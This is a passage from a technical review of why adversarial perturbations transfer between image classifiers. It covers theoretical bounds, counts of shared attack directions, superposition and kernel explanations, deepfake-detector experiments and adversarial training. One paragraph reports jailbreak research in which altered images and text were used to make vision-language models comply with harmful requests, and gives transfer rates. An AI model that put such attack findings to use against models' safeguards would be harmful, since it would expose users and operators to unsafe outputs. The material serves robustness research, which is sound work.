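However, the bound is never above zero. In the most favourable case, the attack always works on $F$ and neither network makes clean errors, which reduces the right-hand side to

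$$\frac{c_G-c_F-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2R_{\min}}}{c_G+\varepsilon}.$$

The proof requires a positive denominator. Smoothness implies that $c_F$ is at least the component of δ along $F$'s gradient, for any image on which the attack works, and that $c_G$ is at most the component of δ along $G$'s gradient. These components differ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2R_{\min}}$, because δ has length at most ε and the two gradients, each scaled to length 1, are at most $\sqrt{2-2R_{\min}}$ apart. The numerator is therefore zero or negative. Failed attacks and clean errors only reduce the bound further.

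Even for two identical networks, where every perturbation that fools one also fools the other, the theorem's lower bound on the transfer probability is zero or negative. The lower bound for untargeted attacks can be positive but, by the same reasoning, only when $G$ misclassifies every image on which the attack fools $F$. Neither bound can therefore predict an intermediate transfer rate at any perturbation size.

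*TRS* also gives an upper bound, which needs the average clean losses $\bar L_F$ and $\bar L_G$, the largest gradient length $B$ and the highest alignment $R_{\max}$:

$$P \le \frac{\bar L_F+\bar L_G}{L_{\min} - \varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+R_{\max}}{2}}\Big) - \beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $L_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either network gives to the target label on any clean input, and the denominator must be positive. Smoother networks and lower alignment both reduce the bound, which supports the paper's main argument that perpendicular gradients limit transfer only if the networks are also smooth.

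With ε = 0.5, $B$ = 5, $R_{\max}$ = 0.2 and perfectly linear losses (β = 0), $L_{\min}$ must exceed 4.44, which means both networks must give the target class a probability below 1.2% on every clean input. If $L_{\min}$ were 6 and the average clean losses were 0.2 each, the transfer probability could be at most 26%, which is informative. But $L_{\min}$ is defined over all inputs, including images of the target class, whose loss for that label is close to zero. Even without those images, the condition soon becomes unrealistic as the allowed perturbation grows. An L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows an L2 length of 1.74, and the same calculation would then require the target class's probability to be below about one in five million.

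An appendix gives a more useful bound for two classes. Suppose an attack fails on the source network for a share $a$ of images, and both networks have clean error rates of at most $e$. Let $\rho$ be the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and perturbed images, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. The attack then fails on the receiving network for at most a share $a + 2e + \rho$ of images.

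In the weak-clues model with equally common classes, the attack turns each class into the other, so the overall distribution stays the same and ρ is zero. With $a$ and $e$ both at 0.3%, the perturbations must fool any equally accurate classifier at least 99.1% of the time. For photographs, ρ is unknown and may be large. If any detector could reliably tell perturbed photographs from clean ones, ρ would be close to 1, so the result would give no guarantee.

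*TRS* trains several networks to classify images together, with penalties for aligned gradients and for large gradients near the training images. On CIFAR-10, under a 50-step PGD attack with an L∞ limit of 0.01, the combined classifier kept 50.5% accuracy with both penalties and 0.0% with the alignment penalty alone. This is consistent with the claim that low alignment is not enough, but it is not a clean test of transfer, because the penalty on large gradients also makes each network harder to attack directly.

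### Counting the directions that fool both networks

A network can usually be fooled by many perturbations of the same image. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated how many mutually perpendicular perturbations could fool one network, and how many of those also fooled another. The more of these directions two networks share, the less precise an attacker has to be to find one that fools both.

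Their method relies on the fact that the squared cosines between a gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. So at most $1/c^2$ perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least $c$ with the gradient, or as many as there are dimensions if that is fewer. In the earlier example, a direct perturbation raises the loss by 2.5. If a rise of 0.5 is enough to fool the network, a perturbation needs a cosine of only 0.2 with the gradient, and up to 25 perpendicular perturbations can succeed.

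The required rise in loss varies between images and is not known in advance, so Tramèr and colleagues tried several values. For each value, they built a set of perpendicular perturbations, and they kept the set with the most perturbations that fooled the source network. They then tested each successful perturbation on the receiving network.

In tests on two fully connected MNIST networks with an L2 limit of 5, an average of 44.28 perturbation directions per image fooled the source network, and 24.87 of those also fooled the receiving network. The most vulnerable images had more than 200 successful directions, out of 784 dimensions. Random perturbations within the space spanned by the successful directions fooled the source network 99% of the time and the receiving network 89% of the time, so the directions belonged to a continuous region rather than being isolated weak spots.

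The figure of about 25 shared directions is specific to this pair of networks. For two convolutional networks, Tramèr and colleagues found 15.18 directions on the source network, and only 2.24 of them transferred. The perturbations were also large. A perturbation of length 5, spread evenly over an MNIST image, changes each pixel by about 18% of the range from black to white.

Another of their methods searched for perturbations within the region around each image where the source network is exactly linear. It fooled the source network on 93% of images, but only 17% of those perturbations transferred, compared with about 95% for a simple gradient step. A more precise attack on one network can therefore transfer much less often.

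### Measuring the gap between decision boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues also compared decision boundaries directly. Starting from a test image, they moved along a straight line until a classifier changed its prediction, and recorded the distance. They repeated this with a second classifier along the same line. The difference between the two distances is the gap between the boundaries in that direction.

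Tramèr and colleagues tested pairs of classifiers drawn from logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network. They measured along three directions from each image: towards an adversarial example for one of the classifiers, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random input that the classifier assigned to another class. For most pairs, the gap between the two classifiers' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either boundary in all three directions. The main exceptions were pairs with the SVM as the source. They attributed these exceptions to the way their SVM handled ten classes.

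For one pair of neural networks, the source network's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the average gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32. A perturbation of length 2 would therefore usually fool both. When the receiving network had been adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, but the total of 2.27 was still less than half the permitted length of 5.

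These measurements help explain why longer perturbations transfer better, but they are averages over small networks on simple data, and the gap for an individual image can be much larger. They also depend on the attack having enough room to overshoot the source network's boundary, which a tight limit on visible change may not allow.

### Shared directions without a source network

For linear classifiers, it is easy to find a direction that works on all of them. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average images of two classes. A linear classifier with weights $w$ gives the positive class a higher average score than the negative class exactly when

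$$w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-) > 0.$$

Moving an image of the positive class along $\mu_- - \mu_+$ must then lower its score. The same direction works on every linear classifier that meets this condition, although some may need a much longer step than others.

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) proves more general results of this type. When linear classifiers separate the same data, some directions produce adversarial perturbations for many classifiers and images at once. Such directions also exist with high probability when the classifiers are trained on independent samples from the same distribution. The paper extends these results to large classes of ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

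Tramèr and colleagues tested the difference between class averages on MNIST 3s and 7s. They moved every test image a distance of 4 towards the average of the other class, without computing a gradient on any network.

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

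The quadratic classifier uses products of pairs of pixels as well as single pixels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the shift fools a non-linear classifier on some inputs if two conditions hold. First, the last layer's weights must point roughly along the difference between the class averages in the layer before it. Second, the earlier layers must turn the shift in the image into a shift in roughly that direction. The convolutional network did not meet the second condition and was the hardest to fool.

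### Two accurate classifiers with nothing to transfer

Despite these results, perturbations made on one classifier don't always fool another, even when both are accurate and neither is robust. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering the same digits. Before the change, perturbations of length 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier more than 60% of the time.

They then gave two pixels in the centre of each image new positive or negative values, with opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Neither pixel reveals the digit by itself, so a linear classifier gains nothing from them and still relies on the digit's shape. But a quadratic classifier can use the product of the two pixels, which is negative for every 3 and positive for every 7.

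Each classifier was still vulnerable to small perturbations. A standard gradient attack on the shape of the digit fooled the linear classifier, while changing the sign of the product of the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation transferred, so the attacker had to combine them to fool both classifiers.

The counterexample shows that accuracy and lack of robustness cannot by themselves explain transfer. The feature account is also insufficient by itself, because both classifiers relied on useful features and each perturbation reversed the feature its own classifier used, yet the perturbations did not transfer. For transfer, the receiving network has to use the same features as the source network, or at least features that respond to the same changes.

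Tramèr and colleagues added a feature that perfectly predicted the label but that one type of classifier could not use. The networks in most transfer experiments can represent very similar functions, so this example does not show that separate networks trained on photographs ever differ this much. Whether such networks actually learn similar functions depends on training and data, not on geometry.

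### Why transfer can work better in one direction

The gradient alignment $R$ between two networks at a given image is the same whichever network is the source, but transfer rates often differ between the two directions because the receiving network's sensitivity also matters. If a direct attack reaches the receiving network's boundary at a distance $D$, the straight-line approximation puts the boundary at a distance $D/R$ along the source network's gradient, and $D$ can be very different for the two networks.

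The linear SVMs in Demontis and colleagues' experiments show how large the effect can be. The average alignment between the weakly and strongly regularised versions was 0.32 in one direction and 0.35 in the other. At ε = 2, perturbations from the strongly regularised SVM gave the weakly regularised one an error rate of 80%, compared with only 11% in the opposite direction. The weakly regularised SVM was also more vulnerable to direct attacks, which gave it an error rate of 100%, compared with 79% for the strongly regularised one.

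Demontis and colleagues reported gradient sizes of 0.16 for a weakly regularised SVM with a curved boundary and 0.08 for a strongly regularised one. A direct attack with ε = 1 produced error rates of 17% and 10% respectively. The gradient halved, but the error rate fell by slightly less than half. This is what one would expect when images lie at different distances from the boundary.

Transfer can also be asymmetric because some attacks stop as soon as they fool the source network. If that network's decision boundary is far from the input, the perturbation has to be longer, which gives it a better chance of crossing the receiving network's boundary too. This could contribute to the asymmetry in Szegedy and colleagues' first transfer experiment, where the two networks had different numbers of units.

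Asymmetry can also arise from differences in what the networks can represent. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* proves, for its simplified setting, that adversarial directions for ReLU networks transfer to linear classifiers but that the reverse need not hold. This suggests that more complex source models transfer better, while Demontis and colleagues found that simpler ones do. The two results are compatible because Demontis and colleagues varied the regularisation within one type of classifier, whereas the theorem compares ReLU networks with linear classifiers.

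### Why targeted transfer is harder

An untargeted perturbation succeeds if any wrong class scores higher than the correct one. A targeted perturbation succeeds only if the target class scores higher than every other class. That means nine other classes when there are ten in total, and 999 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

Suppose a receiving network gives a photograph of a dog scores of 6 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 0 for "horse". A perturbation towards "horse", made on another network, lowers the dog score by 3 and raises the horse score by 3.5. The scores are now 3 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 3.5 for "horse", so the network predicts "cat". The attack has succeeded only as an untargeted attack, because the prediction changed but not to "horse". If the perturbation had twice the effect, as it might on its source network, the scores would be 0, 4 and 7, and the prediction would be "horse".

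Imperfect alignment therefore hurts targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. Lowering the correct class's score may be enough to let a similar class win even if the target's score rises little, in which case only the untargeted attack succeeds.

The difficulty of targeted transfer depends on the networks and the task. Nakkiran's ordinary L∞ attack achieved it about half the time, but the networks had the same design and there were only ten classes. The baseline method in *Everywhere Attack* rarely succeeded when tested in 2025 against transformer-based networks.

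### Recent networks

The strongest correlations between gradient alignment and transfer come from classifiers of digits and malware. Recent results on larger vision networks are harder to interpret because transfer rates alone do not show how the networks' gradients differ. In the 2025 comparison described earlier, an attack computed on a ResNet-18 succeeded about three times as often against DenseNet-121 as against the vision transformer ViT-B. Poor gradient alignment between convolutional networks and transformers could cause this gap, as could smaller gradients in the transformer or clean images that lie further from its decision boundary.

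The same comparison also gives a reason to measure alignment rather than infer it from a network's design. ResNet-101 belongs to the same family as the source network, yet the attack fooled it far less often than it fooled DenseNet-121. Attacking each receiving network directly would show how much of this difference comes from sensitivity, and the cosine between its gradient and the source network's would show how much comes from alignment.

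## Why do separately trained networks respond to the same perturbations?

Separately trained networks respond to the same perturbations largely because similar data leads them to learn similar functions. Sharing an architecture, pretrained weights or a training method makes them more alike. In a comparison of 60 deepfake detectors, transfer was higher between detectors that shared an architecture, a pretraining task or training data, but the size of each effect depended on the attack. Another explanation is that networks represent many features in few dimensions, so the features interfere with each other in similar ways across networks. The data also helps determine which features interfere.

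Near-linearity cannot explain why separately trained networks respond to the same perturbations. The untrained random networks that Bubeck and colleagues studied have adversarial examples. But two such networks with independent weights have almost perpendicular gradients, so a perturbation made for one should affect the other about as little as random noise does.

### Five architectures and one source network

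Ilyas and colleagues argue that perturbations transfer because non-robust features belong to the distribution of images, so networks trained on separate samples from it tend to learn the same ones. A perturbation that reverses such a feature will then affect every network that uses it. This could explain why some of Szegedy and colleagues' perturbations transferred between networks that had no training images in common.

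The account also predicts that the source network's perturbations will more often fool architectures that do well on clean images after perturbation learning with fixed targets. A new network trained this way does well only if it picks up the features in those perturbations. An architecture that learns these features easily should also learn them from ordinary images, which would make it more vulnerable to the perturbations.

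To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images perturbed using a ResNet-50, with fixed targets. They compared each architecture's accuracy on clean test images with its transfer rate, which is how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a network of that architecture trained on ordinary images. Architectures with higher accuracy also had higher transfer rates. The two measurements come from different networks with different training sets, so the relationship must reflect something about the architectures.

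With only five architectures, the strength of the relationship between accuracy and transfer is very uncertain. If the two were unrelated, the architectures would rank in the same order on both about once in 120 times, so a perfect match would probably not be luck. But even a correlation of 0.9 across five independent points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.99, and architectures are not independent, since designers borrow from earlier networks.

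Testing more architectures would narrow the interval but would not rule out other explanations. An architecture similar to ResNet-50 might learn well from ResNet-50's perturbations and share its weaknesses for reasons that have little to do with the data. Repeating the experiment with a different source architecture would test this explanation, because architectures similar to the new source should then rank higher. Alternatively, some architectures may respond more strongly to faint patterns of any kind, which would raise both measurements. Attacking each network directly would help reveal this.

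### Perturbations computed before training

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, showed that architecture and data can largely determine a network's perturbations before training begins. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly training on one image affects a network's output on another. For images $x$ and $x'$ and a network $f$ with weights $w$, it is

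$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x').$$

The kernel is large when the same changes to the weights raise the output for both images. A training step that raises the output for $x'$ then also raises it for $x$. If the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the weights are perpendicular, a small training step on one image barely changes the output for the other.

In an ordinary network, the kernel changes as the weights change. In an infinitely wide network trained in very small steps, it stays fixed and depends on the architecture but not on the random starting weights. This is the lazy training that Kumano and colleagues assumed in their theory of wide networks. Let $X$ be the training images, $Y$ their labels and η the learning rate. If the network trains on squared error for a time $t$, its output, averaged over random starts, is

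$$f_t(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,t}\big)\,Y.$$

With long training, the exponential term decays to zero, leaving a sum of the training labels with weights that depend on the kernel. Anyone who knows the architecture and the training data can take the gradient of this function with respect to $x$ and compute a fast gradient sign perturbation before any network is trained.

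Tsilivis and Kempe compared the kernel's perturbations with ones computed on real networks. They trained wide networks with one hidden layer on tasks from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a small learning rate to keep the networks close to the theory. The kernel's perturbations fooled the trained networks and resembled the perturbations computed on them. Under these conditions, networks with different random seeds share perturbations because they all learn nearly the same function.

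The same formula divides the network's final output into features. If $v_i$ is an eigenvector of the matrix $\Theta(X,X)$, scaled to length 1, and $\mu_i$ is its eigenvalue, the corresponding feature is

$$f^{(i)}(x) = \frac{1}{\mu_i}\,\Theta(x,X)\,v_i\,(v_i \cdot Y),$$

and the features add up to the output after long training. A network learns features with large eigenvalues first. When η times $t$ equals 1, for example, a feature with an eigenvalue of 5 is 99% complete and one with an eigenvalue of 0.05 is only 5% complete. Tsilivis and Kempe found that robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues, so a wide network learns them early.

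They also compared the kernels of seven architectures on the task of telling cars from aeroplanes. For a photograph of a car, the five leading features looked similar in all seven. Because the different architectures were trained on the same images, this suggests that the similarity comes at least partly from the data. However, the leading features tend to be robust, while small perturbations mainly exploit non-robust features, which could differ more between architectures.

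The kernel results show that similar perturbations can arise without similar starting weights. They don't show how much this explains about transfer between practical networks, whose kernels often change substantially during training.

### Architecture, pretraining and data in deepfake detectors

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separately estimated how architecture, pretraining and training data affect transfer. They trained 60 detectors to classify pictures of faces as authentic or manipulated, one for each combination of six architectures (three convolutional networks and three transformers), two pretraining tasks (ImageNet classification and face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the training sets each covered one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth combined them all.

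For each detector, they then perturbed 2,000 manipulated pictures, within an L∞ limit of 8/255, to make the detector classify them as authentic. They used a version of AutoAttack and a second attack they call CW–EOT. CW–EOT pushes a picture past the decision boundary by a set margin and averages over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise, so the perturbation has to work under all of these. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on their source detectors. On other detectors, the average success rate was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW–EOT.

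To isolate a factor, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, keeping the other factors the same. The table gives the difference in transfer rate, in percentage points.

| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| The same architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| The same pretraining task | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| The same type of manipulation in training | 3.2 | 19.0 |
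| Only the architecture family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight differences are statistically significant. A shared architecture mattered most for AutoAttack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered most for CW–EOT. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different similarities between networks, but they did not measure gradients or internal representations.

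*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found that perturbations that exploit defects of a single network tend to stop working after small random changes to the image. An attack that averages over such changes should avoid these perturbations and rely more on features of the data. This could explain both CW–EOT's higher transfer rate and the greater effect of shared training data.

The estimate for architecture may include some effect of pretraining. Two detectors with the same architecture and pretraining task probably started from the same pretrained weights, which would make them similar even if architecture alone had no effect. By the study's design, 40 of the 90 comparisons behind that estimate are between such detectors. In the other 50, the detectors had different pretraining tasks, so they could not have shared pretrained weights. The study also trained only one detector for each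 combination of factors, so the results do not show how much transfer varies with the random seed.

Perturbations still transferred between less similar detectors. Mamede and colleagues looked only at source detectors that had a different architecture from the receiving detector and had not trained on all of its manipulated images. If an attacker could try every perturbation from these sources and use the best one for each picture, an average of 64.5% of pictures would fool the receiving detector. This is an upper bound because the attacker chooses each perturbation after seeing which ones work. The sources could still share the receiving detector's pretraining task, and all 60 detectors trained on images from the same collection of videos.

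### Classifiers with hand-designed features

In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested receiving classifiers that use hand-designed features instead of learning features from pixels. The features are histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a method from before deep learning became common. HOG divides an image into small cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell point in each direction. A simple classifier then learns to predict the class from these measurements.

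Hsain and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to generate perturbations on a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 4/255. These perturbations reduced the accuracy of the classifiers based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) by between 16.6% and 59.1% in relative terms. AlexNet, a convolutional network, had a relative drop of 14.4%, from 90% to 77%. The researchers concluded that vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classification and does not depend on learning features from pixels.

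That conclusion is too strong, because they measured accuracy on the classifiers' training images. The table covers one of their HOG settings and adds cross-validation accuracy, which is measured on clean images left out of a classifier's training.

| Classifier | Clean, left out of training | Clean, used in training | Perturbed, used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
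| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% |
| SVM with a curved boundary | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% |

The curved SVM had the largest drop, but its accuracy on perturbed images was close to its accuracy on clean images it had never seen, so the perturbations may have done little more than stop it from recognising images it had memorised. The nearest-neighbour classifier has the same problem, since a clean training image is its own nearest neighbour. The linear SVM provides better evidence because its accuracy fell from 42.0% to 27.4% even though it had memorised hardly anything.

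Even that drop could be an effect of noise, because Hsain and colleagues compared clean images with two kinds of adversarial example but not with images that had random changes of the same size. Fine noise also creates false edges, which could disrupt an edge-based method without carrying any class information. If the adversarial perturbations caused a larger drop than such noise, the study would be good evidence that shared data can produce transfer without a shared architecture.

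PGD was the stronger attack on VGG16 itself, but it transferred less well than the fast gradient sign method in every comparison with a HOG-based classifier. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD's extra steps exploit features that only the source network uses. Tramèr and colleagues had also found that a more precise attack on the source network could transfer less often.

### A shared training method

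Adversarial training seems to make networks more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measures how similar two networks are in their sensitivity to perturbations, using both ordinary and adversarially trained (robust) classifiers. The similarity was consistently positive between robust networks, even when their architectures differed, but near zero between two ordinary networks and between an ordinary and a robust one. Transfer followed the same pattern, and between robust networks ordinary PGD performed about as well as an attack designed for transfer.

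*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations made on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made on normally trained networks, and attributes this to features that reflect common visual concepts. An image may contain many faint features that predict its class but only a few robust ones, so networks limited to robust features would be more likely to learn the same ones.

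The near-zero similarity between ordinary networks counts against the claim that any two networks learn similar non-robust features. It does not refute the claim, because even weakly aligned gradients can produce some transfer. Two networks could each use many non-robust features but share only some of them.

### How compression could produce shared weaknesses

Gorton and Lewis linked adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to explain transfer in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They argue that how features interfere depends partly on correlations in the data, so networks trained on similar data develop similar interference patterns and the same perturbations fool them.

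They tested the idea on an artificial task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network compresses the inputs into a few internal numbers and then computes a score for every class. In the simplest version, both steps are linear. If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the weights that read out the scores for classes $j$ and $k$, the L2 perturbation that most raises the score of $k$ relative to $j$ points along

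$$W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

Suppose a network has five classes, one input for each, and only two internal dimensions. It represents the classes as arrows of length 1, evenly spaced around a circle in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Each input moves the internal point along its class's arrow, and a class's score is the point's position along that arrow. If the input is 1 for class 1 and 0.3 for each of the others, class 1 gets the highest score, 0.70.

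An attacker wants the network to answer class 2. The formula gives changes in the ratio −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12, so the inputs for classes 3 and 5 change more than those for classes 1 and 2. A small perturbation in this direction changes the evidence to 0.90, 0.40, 0.47, 0.30 and 0.13. Class 1 still has by far the most evidence, so it is still the correct answer. But the network now scores class 2 at 0.48 and class 1 at 0.44, so it wrongly answers class 2.

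A second network might have the same five arrows but arrange the classes in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. On the same perturbed input, its score for class 1 rises from 0.70 to 0.71, and its answer stays correct. The perturbation does not transfer because different classes interfere in the two networks, even though both have the same amount of compression and gave the same answer to the original input.

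Attacks on trained networks closely matched the formula. The average cosine similarity between PGD perturbations and the predicted direction was 0.97 with six classes and two internal dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes and 30 dimensions. When there were as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues made 1,000 attempts and found no perturbation that caused an error without changing the correct answer.

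One experiment on transfer used seven classes and two internal dimensions, and varied how often evidence for different classes appeared together. Networks were trained from different random seeds, and 45 pairs of them were tested for each kind of data.

| Correlations in the data | Arrangement of the classes in different networks | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Varies freely | 5% |
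| Classes correlated in pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Each class correlated with its neighbours in a ring | Nearly identical | 98% |

The result supports a causal link because Stevinson and colleagues directly changed the correlations rather than only comparing existing datasets. The networks did not need to represent the classes in the same directions. If a single rotation turns every arrow in one network into the corresponding arrow in another, the angles between classes are the same in both networks, and so is the best perturbation of the input.

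The tests on real images examine the structure of attacks, not transfer. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they calculated how much the perturbation changed each class's score and compared this with the pattern predicted from the last layer's weights. They left out the original class and the class the network predicted after the attack, because an attack affects those by design.

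On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two patterns fell from 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions to 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Networks trained from different seeds also had similar angles between classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between seeds was 0.99 with two dimensions and 0.80 with ten.

The 0.89 is unsurprising, because a strong match with the last layer's weights is almost inevitable when the narrow layer has only two dimensions. The class scores are weighted sums of the numbers in that layer, so any movement in it affects all the classes at once, and few directions will move an image from one class to another. Such a narrow layer also reduced accuracy on clean images to 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional layer.

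Stevinson and colleagues also trained networks without a narrow layer and varied weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. With strong weight decay, most of the variation in the internal numbers was in six dimensions, and the correlation was 0.79. With the weakest weight decay, most of the variation was in 29 dimensions, and the correlation was 0.14. Interference between classes therefore explains little about how attacks affect other classes in the less compressed networks, although features in earlier layers might also interfere.

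The claim is only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary. The superposition account fits the view that transfer comes from the data, because correlations in the data determine how the classes are arranged. Explaining perturbation learning through superposition also requires similar interference in both networks. The synthetic networks would be convenient for testing this explanation, because researchers could control how similar the interference is.

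### The same function with different internal representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes to a network's input from changes to its internal representation, the numbers that a layer computes from the input. The paper proves that if two networks compute the same function, every input perturbation that fools one also fools the other, but this need not hold for perturbations of the representation.

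Let the first network compute a representation $\phi(x)$ with $H$ numbers and then an output $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. Build a second network from any invertible matrix $Q$, with the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^\top w$. Its output for an input with any perturbation δ is

$$(Q^\top w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta)\big) = w\cdot\phi(x+\delta),$$

because $Q$ and its inverse cancel. The two networks therefore give identical outputs for every perturbed input.

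If we add the same change $r$ directly to each network's representation, the first network's output changes by $w \cdot r$, but the second's changes by $w \cdot (Qr)$, since $r$ did not pass through $Q^{-1}$. For example, the first network might have a representation with two numbers and use only the first. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, the second network uses only the second number, so raising the first number changes only the first network's output.

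With a random rotation or reflection, the most effective change for the first network has a proportion $R$ of its effect on the second, where $R$ is the cosine of a random angle in $H$ dimensions. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its average size is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

For $H$ = 512, this is about 3.5%. Gupta and colleagues also give a bound which implies that, for a representation of this size, the probability that at least 20% of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below one in 10,000.

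They tested the distinction on ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, which differed only in random seed and were about 95% accurate. They searched for a single perturbation that would make one, three, five or seven of the networks assign 20 images from one class to a chosen target class, then tried it on the other networks. Input perturbations worked about as well on the other networks, or slightly less well. Perturbations of an internal layer worked much less well, although those at the first layer tested sometimes transferred.

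Their L∞ limits for the perturbations ranged from 0.25 to 1. If these are on the 0-to-1 scale for colour values, even the smallest limit allows changes of 64 levels out of 255, which are easy to see. A perturbation that large could contain visible features of the target class, so the high transfer rate is weak evidence that small ones transfer. The contrast between the input and internal layers is still informative, because all ten networks had the same architecture and training data but probably arranged their internal features differently.

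Gupta and colleagues used this distinction to explain a result about vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In 2024, two research groups found that images altered to make one such model comply with harmful requests did not work on other models, even though altered text often did. In many of these models, an image encoder processes the picture, and an adapter converts the result into a form that a language model can use. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image therefore acts on the language model more like a change to its internal representation than like ordinary input.

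Their measurements partly support this. After the adapter, no two of the models they compared represented images similarly. When they optimised the attack directly on the representation after the adapter, it transferred to other models, which suggests that differences between adapters had blocked transfer before. Text attacks made on two models at a time transferred to some of the 14 others, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Attacks on internal representations also transferred between fine-tuned versions of one language model, whose representations were very similar.

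However, the proof does not predict that altered images will fail to transfer. All the models receive the same pixels, which count as input under the theorem, so models that computed the same function of the pixels would share every image perturbation. The failure to transfer means that the models respond differently to altered images, even if they give similar answers about ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues plausibly suggest that each adapter learns its own way of converting images, but this explanation is not part of the theorem.

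The proof leaves a similar gap for image classifiers. It explains why different internal representations don't prevent transfer, but not why separate networks should learn the same function. Two networks that agree on natural photographs may still disagree on nearby images, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with their altered digits.

### Separating the causes

These explanations are largely compatible because they concern different stages of the same process. The data contains the features a network can learn, the architecture and training method affect which of them it does learn, and compression affects how those features interfere with one another. Together, these factors determine how the network responds to a perturbed input. This is consistent with the poor transfer that Li and colleagues found between networks trained by different methods, since the networks learned from the same images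 but their training methods made different features useful.

How much each cause contributes remains uncertain. An experiment could train several architectures on three kinds of training set: identical images, separate samples from the same source, and images of the same classes collected elsewhere. Each combination would need several networks with independent starting weights. Transfer between networks trained on separate samples from the same source should be almost as high as between those trained on identical images if useful features in the data cause it, but clearly lower if it depends on quirks of particular training images. Dividing each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the receiving network would help separate shared weaknesses from general fragility.

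Changing the data cannot isolate the effect of interference, because it also changes the useful features. Researchers could instead fix the weights of a narrow last layer before training three networks on the same images. Two networks would have the same arrangement of classes, and the third would have the same weight vectors assigned to different classes, like the two orders around the circle in the example above. If perturbations transferred well between the first two but poorly to the third, even though it was just as accurate and as vulnerable to direct attacks, the pattern of interference would itself affect transfer. If they transferred equally well among all three, the features that the networks learn in earlier layers would be the more likely cause.

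## What changes when a network is trained on perturbed images with correct labels?

A network trained on perturbed images with correct labels relies less on features that a small perturbation can reverse, provided the training program recomputes the perturbations as the network changes. This procedure, called adversarial training, also moves the decision boundary further from the images and makes the network's gradients easier for people to interpret, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Perturbations computed on a network given mild adversarial training transfer better than those computed on an ordinary network. If someone computes the training perturbations only once, before training begins, the network may instead learn to confuse the classes, even though every label is correct.

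### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average loss small after an attacker has done the worst that the limit allows to every image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The label $y$ is always correct. For each batch of images, the program first holds the weights fixed and runs PGD to approximate the maximum. It then holds the perturbed images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. The next attack uses the updated network, so the perturbations change throughout training.

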